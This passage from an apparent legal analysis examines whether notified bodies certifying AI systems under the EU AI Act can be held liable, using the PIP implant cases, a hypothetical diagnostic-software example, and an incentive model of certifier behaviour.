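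The highest courts of France and Germany disagree about what the CE marking means to the public. The French view seems closer to how buyers behave, at least for distributors, who treated the marking as a feature of the product in their contracts with PIP. But the German court applied a stricter test by asking whether particular patients had relied on TÜV's expertise.

Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, which covers harmful events since January 2009, a tort claim generally follows the law of the country where the damage occurs. Someone harmed by a certified AI system in Germany would normally have to sue under German law and could not simply choose the French rules, even if the certifier were French.

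### The German test applied to the AI Act

In *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, Winau, Kaiser and colleagues applied the German test to the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. They expected the contract route to fail again, because people who walk past a facial recognition camera have no contact with the certifier and usually cannot see the CE marking. The final Act does not change this.

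They thought a claim for breach of a protective law was possible. Such a claim requires that the Act protects individuals, that the certifier's duties serve this purpose, and that a right to damages fits the liability system. *Schmitt* does not settle these points for AI. Winau and colleagues note that the court's finding about protection concerned only the device directive, but its warning that protection does not imply a right to damages applies to product safety law more widely. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen read the ruling more generously, as creating a duty of care towards users of any product that notified bodies check under the New Approach.

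The Act's protective purpose is fairly easy to show. Winau and colleagues relied on the draft's recitals about health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 1 of the final Act makes a high level of protection for all three an express purpose. It also mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment. These are public interests that would rarely support one person's claim, but the German test allows a statute to protect the public as well as individuals.

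The Act also gives individuals some remedies. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, and people affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation. A certifier could argue that lawmakers considered remedies and left out damages. That argument would rule out a right to damages under the Act itself, but probably not under national law, because the recitals state that the complaint procedure leaves existing EU and national remedies intact.

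The certifier's duties resemble those in the PIP litigation, and the final Act also requires notified bodies to be independent and carry insurance. Winau and colleagues concluded from similar provisions that the assessment exists to protect the people a system affects. The case for liability is even stronger for AI in medical devices, because Winau and colleagues report that most scholars accept liability under the current device regulation too.

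For biometric systems, a certifier has a better counterargument than TÜV had, because a provider that fully applies harmonised standards may assess its own system. The certifier can argue that lawmakers therefore cannot have thought an outside check was always essential. But the option to self-assess only affects whether a provider needs a certifier. Once hired, the certifier has the same duties whether or not the provider had a choice.

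Under the rules, a public authority assesses police systems instead of a notified body. This helps the claimant because it supports the Bundesgerichtshof's comparison between private certifiers and state regulators. It would be odd if a person misidentified by a police system could claim against the state for a careless assessment, while a person misidentified by a shop's system had no claim against a private certifier for the same mistake.

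### Crowds, and harm to rights

Showing that a right to damages fits the liability system is harder. German scholars generally expect a protective law to cover a definable group. Winau and colleagues accepted that facial recognition can affect an unlimited number of people with nothing in common, but argued that the Act allows it in public places only in exceptional cases.

That reply does not work well for private certifiers. The ban and its exceptions concern live identification by the police, and a public authority assesses police systems anyway. A private certifier would assess a system for a stadium or a chain of shops. A better reply is that far fewer people could sue than are scanned. If a stadium's system scans 40,000 fans and wrongly flags 12 of them, only those 12 are likely to have suffered a loss worth claiming, and they would still have to prove a culpable breach that caused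 it. The device directive also protected "third parties", and hundreds of thousands of women received PIP's implants.

The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. The Bundesgerichtshof had no doubt that the device rules covered dangers to health, but it did not have to consider discrimination or privacy. Winau and colleagues argued that the certifier's duties under the Act also protect fundamental rights. That is a reasonable reading of Article 1, but German law compensates non-material harm mainly in cases of injury to body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination, and of serious violations of personality rights.

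Suppose the stadium's system mistakes a fan for someone on its list of banned visitors. If guards lock him in a room for two hours, he has a familiar kind of claim for loss of freedom. If they only turn him away, he may be able to recover the price of his ticket, but a court might not consider the humiliation serious enough for compensation.

He would probably fare better under French law, which compensates moral harm more readily. The anxiety awards are less certain to extend to people who only learn that a faulty system scanned them, because the women with PIP implants had received official medical advice and faced a real risk of complications.

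Winau and colleagues thought the Bundesgerichtshof's argument about incentives applied especially strongly to AI because the requirements are so vague. A certifier must decide, for example, whether training data are representative enough. If it refuses a certificate, the provider may sue over the delay, and the certifier cannot point to a precise rule in its defence. Approval then looks safer than refusal, unless injured people can sue as well. The final Act softened the draft's wording, so data must now be "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors. This gives certifiers more room for judgement, which should make it harder for providers or injured people to prove that a certifier was at fault.

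Other scholars are similarly divided, according to Winau and colleagues. Grützmacher considered many provisions of the draft AI Act protective. Wagner and Gärtner supported the incentives argument for medical devices, while Nietsch and Osmanovic criticised it. Beyerbach and Brüggemeier opposed making device certifiers liable, partly because the manufacturer is already responsible for the product. Brüggemeier nevertheless criticised the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Schmitt*.

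The Bundesgerichtshof has answered these objections for medical devices, so a German court would probably allow a claim by a patient injured by a carelessly certified diagnostic system. A claim over a biometric system that caused no physical harm is much less certain to succeed. A court could accept that the Act protects the claimant's rights and still find that German law offers little or no compensation for the violation.

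## Proof, fines and incentives for certifiers of AI systems

Suppose a German company sells software that looks for lung tumours on CT scans. A notified body certifies it in autumn 2028, shortly after the AI Act's rules for medical devices start to apply. The company's test results, which the notified body has on file, show that the software found 94% of tumours overall but only 28 out of 40 (70%) in patients with scarring from old tuberculosis. The notified body does not ask the company about the gap.

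In 2029 the software misses a tumour in a German patient with scarred lungs, and the radiologist relies on the result. Another scan finds the tumour ten months later, when surgeons can no longer remove it. The company has gone bankrupt, so the patient sues the notified body.

### Where the patient's claim is strong

The software could not have reached the market without a notified body. According to a presentation by BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, the current device rules put diagnostic software in the highest risk class if decisions based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. The notified body examines the technical documentation of each device in that class. In lower classes it can examine only a sample, which would give it a better excuse for missing a weakness.

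The breach is also fairly clear. Chance is unlikely to explain the result of 28 out of 40, because the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 55% to 82%. If the company had tested only ten such tumours and found eight, the interval would have run from about 49% to 94%, and there might have been no gap. The notified body should still have asked for more tests in that case.

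The notified body's best defence would be that the company had followed a harmonised standard that did not require separate results for patients with scarred lungs. The notified body could then rely on the legal presumption that the software complied. That defence is weaker when the file contains specific evidence of a problem.

German courts already treat the device rules as protective law, and a growing tumour is the kind of physical harm those rules cover. If the notified body is liable, the company's bankruptcy does not reduce what the patient can recover from that body, because German law makes each wrongdoer responsible for the same damage liable for all of it. The wrongdoers must then settle their shares among themselves.

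### Getting hold of the file

The patient may not know that the notified body saw the figures. The French PIP claimants could use evidence from a criminal investigation, but a careless assessment without fraud would probably not lead to one.

Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years. Member states must decide how the documentation stays available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt, but this does not give patients access. Under medical device law, however, an authority that believes a device has caused damage must, on request, help the injured patient obtain the manufacturer's documents, unless the courts normally handle disclosure. Those documents do not include the notified body's own notes.

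A German judge can order a party to produce a document that the other side has referred to, but will not let a claimant search the whole file in the hope of finding something. The judge may also expect a defendant who alone knows the facts to explain them. In France, a claimant with a legitimate reason can ask a court to secure evidence before trial.

Winau and colleagues conclude that a claim's practical value depends on the burden of proof and the evidence the injured person can obtain. They cite Grützmacher's point that complex, constantly changing AI systems make causation hard to prove even against the provider.

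### What careful testing would have changed

If TÜV had stopped PIP's sales in time, later patients could not have received the implants. But the scan patient would have had a tumour anyway, so she must show that further tests would have confirmed the weakness, that the notified body would then have refused the certificate or made the company correct the software, and that her doctors would have found the tumour as a result.

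If a corrected version would have found 94% of tumours in scarred lungs too, it would have missed 6 out of 100, whereas the certified version misses 30. The weakness therefore explains 24 of the 30 misses, or 80%. If early surgery cures 60% of these patients and late treatment cures none, the chance that a proper assessment would have led to her cure is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

A German judge must be firmly convinced that the breach caused the initial injury, which here is the untreated tumour's growth, and an 80% probability may not be enough. The standard is lower for later consequences, such as the lost cure. French law compensates people for losing a chance, so a French court could award a share of the full loss.

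In Germany, doctors who make a gross error have to prove that it did not cause the harm. In 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof extended this rule to pool lifeguards and to an emergency-call service, since both have duties to protect life and health. The patient has a promising argument that the rule should also cover certifiers, although ignoring one line in a test report might not count as gross neglect.

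The calculation also assumes that the notified body would have required a correction. If it would have required only a warning in the instructions, she must show that the radiologist would have read the warning and checked the scan more closely.

### When the software changes after certification

The claim is weaker if the hospital was using a later version. Suppose the certified version found 94% of tumours in scarred lungs, and an update six months later reduced this to 70%. The original assessment then would not have harmed her. She would have to show that the notified body should have stopped the update, or should have discovered it at an audit.

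The *EU AI Act* (AGORA, 2024) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If the company hid the change, the notified body has a good defence unless there were signs of it.

Another presentation from BVMed covers systems that keep learning after sale. It cites guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group that changes approved in advance need no new approval under the device rules, as under the AI Act. The patient could then argue that the notified body approved too wide a range of changes. For instance, it might have allowed retraining as long as overall accuracy stayed above 90%, with no minimum accuracy for particular groups of patients.

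### Whether the AI Act will still cover medical devices

Medical devices remain under the AI Act's assessment rules. The July 2026 amendment moved only machinery out, and it broadened the assessment of medical AI. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the original Article 43(3) added certain checks on technical documentation to the device procedure. The European Union's amending regulation adds an assessment of the provider's quality system for AI, followed by surveillance. However, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there.

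The pending reform of medical device law could go much further by taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act, as the July amendment did for machinery. The European Commission's *Vereinfachung der Vorschriften über Medizinprodukte und In-vitro-Diagnostika* (2025) would do this by amending the Act's list of product laws. Parliament's public health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states must also agree before the reform becomes law.

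The digital industry association Bitkom supports the move, and its *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) argues that it would spare manufacturers double regulation. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) fears a period in which the AI Act's requirements have lapsed and no replacements apply. It wants lawmakers to drop the change or write the requirements into device law. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of the 12 EU product laws it examined, though the TÜV companies behind it would lose work if the checks disappeared.

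If the move went ahead, the patient could still sue, because a notified body would still certify the software under device law. But she could no longer rely on the AI Act's detailed data rules, which make it easier to show what the notified body should have checked.

The proposal would also change how device law classifies software. If diagnostic software dropped into the lowest class, it would generally not need certification by a notified body, so there would be no certifier to sue.

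### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. The court can presume a defect if the defendant refuses, or if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

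None of this applies to a claim against a notified body. The directive makes manufacturers, component makers, importers, authorised representatives and some other businesses in the supply chain liable, but not certifiers. The patient can therefore use the most helpful rules of evidence only against a bankrupt company, and must rely on the ordinary rules against the certifier, which can pay. She can still sue the notified body because the directive leaves fault-based claims under national law intact.

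It may also give her another solvent defendant. If the company built its software on someone else's model and that model was defective, the model's supplier may be liable as a component maker. Documents disclosed in that case could help her against the notified body. Device manufacturers must also arrange financial cover for product liability, and an insurance policy may still pay after a bankruptcy. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, but does not require them to.

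The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have helped claimants prove causation. Its disclosure rules covered providers and users of high-risk systems, not notified bodies. But its presumption of a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output was not limited to providers and users, so a claimant could have tried to use it against a certifier.

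Even if adopted, the draft might not have helped the patient. Its recitals excluded harm from a human decision when the AI system had only given advice, and her radiologist made the final decision. People harmed by automatic decisions therefore lost more from the withdrawal than patients whose doctors use AI as an aid.

### Fines and insurance

Under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, notified bodies faced an express fine only for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to Winau and colleagues. Article 99(4) of the final Act goes much further. It allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, if a notified body breaches:

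- Article 31, on matters such as independence, competence and insurance
- parts of Article 33, on subcontracting
- Article 34, which requires it to verify conformity under the prescribed procedures

Certifying the scan software without a proper examination could breach Article 34. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Union's July 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A certifier in either group with a turnover of €40 million could therefore be fined at most €1.2 million.

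The list omits Article 44, on withdrawing certificates, so an authority would have to treat a failure to withdraw one as a breach of Article 34. Member states must set penalties for other infringements by "operators", but the definition of that term in the text from AGORA does not include notified bodies.

It is also unclear whether the fines reach device certifiers that assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act. The Act defines a notified body as one notified under the Act "and other relevant Union harmonisation legislation", which could mean that a body must be notified under both.

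A fine would not compensate the patient, but insurance might. Article 31 requires certifiers to carry liability insurance, as the old device directive did, but sets no minimum amount. A policy that easily covers a claim for one missed tumour could run out if the same software missed tumours at hundreds of hospitals.

### How competition can reward careless certifiers

Winau and colleagues use a game-theoretic model to show why certifiers need the threat of liability or fines. A certifier earns a fee *c*. Careful testing costs *k*, partly offset by *b*, the value the certifier places on doing its job properly. A careless certifier skips the tests and issues a "courtesy certificate". Neither providers nor users can tell careful certifiers from careless ones in advance.

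When certifiers compete on price, fees fall towards the cost of the work. Careless certifiers have lower costs, so they undercut the careful ones and drive them out of the market. Buyers can then no longer trust the CE marking.

Liability and fines change the calculation. Let 1 − α be the share of products that do not comply, *h* the damages, *s* the fine and ϑ the chance that a wrongful certificate comes to light. The certifier's profit on each certificate is then:

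- *c* − (*k* − *b*) if it tests carefully
- *c* − (1 − α)(*h* + *s*)ϑ if it does not

Suppose the fee is €50,000, careful testing costs a net €20,000, one product in five does not comply, and damages and fines total €1 million.

| Chance of detection | Profit from careless certifying | Profit from careful testing |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | €40,000 | €30,000 |
| 10% | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| 15% | €20,000 | €30,000 |
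| 25% | €0 | €30,000 |
| 40% | −€30,000 | €30,000 |

Careful testing is more profitable than careless certifying once the chance of detection exceeds 10%, although careless certifying only loses money above 25%. The 10% threshold matters more in a competitive market, because below it careless certifiers have lower total costs and can undercut careful ones. The size of the fee doesn't affect this threshold, because careful and careless certifiers earn the same fee.

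The result depends heavily on the share of products that are non-compliant. If that share falls from one in five to one in fifty, the expected penalty is at most €20,000, even if detection is certain. When most products comply, a careless certifier rarely approves anything harmful, so liability gives it little reason to test.

But providers may choose not to comply if certifiers are careless, and the resulting bad products eventually expose the carelessness. In the model, an opportunistic provider complies only if the chance of meeting a careful certifier, multiplied by the extra revenue from certification, covers the net cost of compliance. If the net cost is €300,000 and the extra revenue is €1 million, that chance must be at least 30%.

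The model also assumes that every detected failure leads to both a claim and a fine. The implant litigation suggests otherwise, as Schmitt lost and the French cases took many years. If only half of the detected failures cost the certifier anything, the 10% threshold doubles to 20%. Insurance weakens the incentive further unless insurers charge careless certifiers more. But the model leaves out damage to reputation, which could lose a certifier more business than a single judgment would.

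Winau and colleagues think liability works better when users can see that a product does not comply, and fines work better when they cannot. Missed tumours mostly fall in the second group, because one patient cannot tell whether the software has a weakness or just made an occasional mistake. An authority with results from many hospitals could see the pattern. A fan wrongly turned away by a stadium's facial recognition system knows at once that the system made a mistake, but not whether the certifier was careless.

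### The risk of scarce or over-cautious certifiers

Liability can also make certifiers too cautious. Suppose a careful certifier still has a 1% chance per certificate of being wrongly found negligent by a court and paying €1 million. That adds €10,000 to its expected costs, a fifth of the fee in the example. It also raises the threshold for careful testing from 10% to 15%, because careful work no longer fully protects the certifier. The certifier might charge more, demand unnecessary tests or turn away unusual products.

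Delays also harm patients, because doctors cannot use a helpful diagnostic tool to find tumours until it is certified. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) already considers certifying medical software too complex, slow and expensive, and wants notified bodies to have more capacity. Few bodies are likely to be designated for AI at first, so losing even one could matter.

Where the rules allow self-assessment, higher fees could also lead providers to avoid certifiers. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for a TÜV company, recommend mandatory independent audits. These would prevent providers from avoiding certifiers but require many more assessors.

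These are better arguments for clear standards and affordable insurance than for exempting certifiers. A claimant still has to prove fault, and a certifier that records why it accepted a result can defend itself. German companies have also kept entering the market since the Bundesgerichtshof made such claims possible in 2020. DEKRA, for example, obtained its accreditation for biometric AI in 2026.

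### Auditors of general-purpose models

Companies that audit general-purpose models are not notified bodies, so the AI Act's insurance duty and its fines for notified bodies do not apply to them. A developer can sell its model without a certificate from them, so they have none to withdraw. That makes a claim modelled on *Schmitt* difficult, because TÜV's duties came from the directive and from its role in giving PIP access to the market. In Germany, an injured person would have trouble finding a protective law that the auditor had breached. French law is more promising because an outsider can sue over a breach of contract that causes damage, but the claimant would have to show what the auditor had agreed to test. If the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, a claim might have to be brought against the EU instead. Auditors that the developer chooses and pays have much the same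 incentive problem as notified bodies, and less legal risk to discourage careless work.
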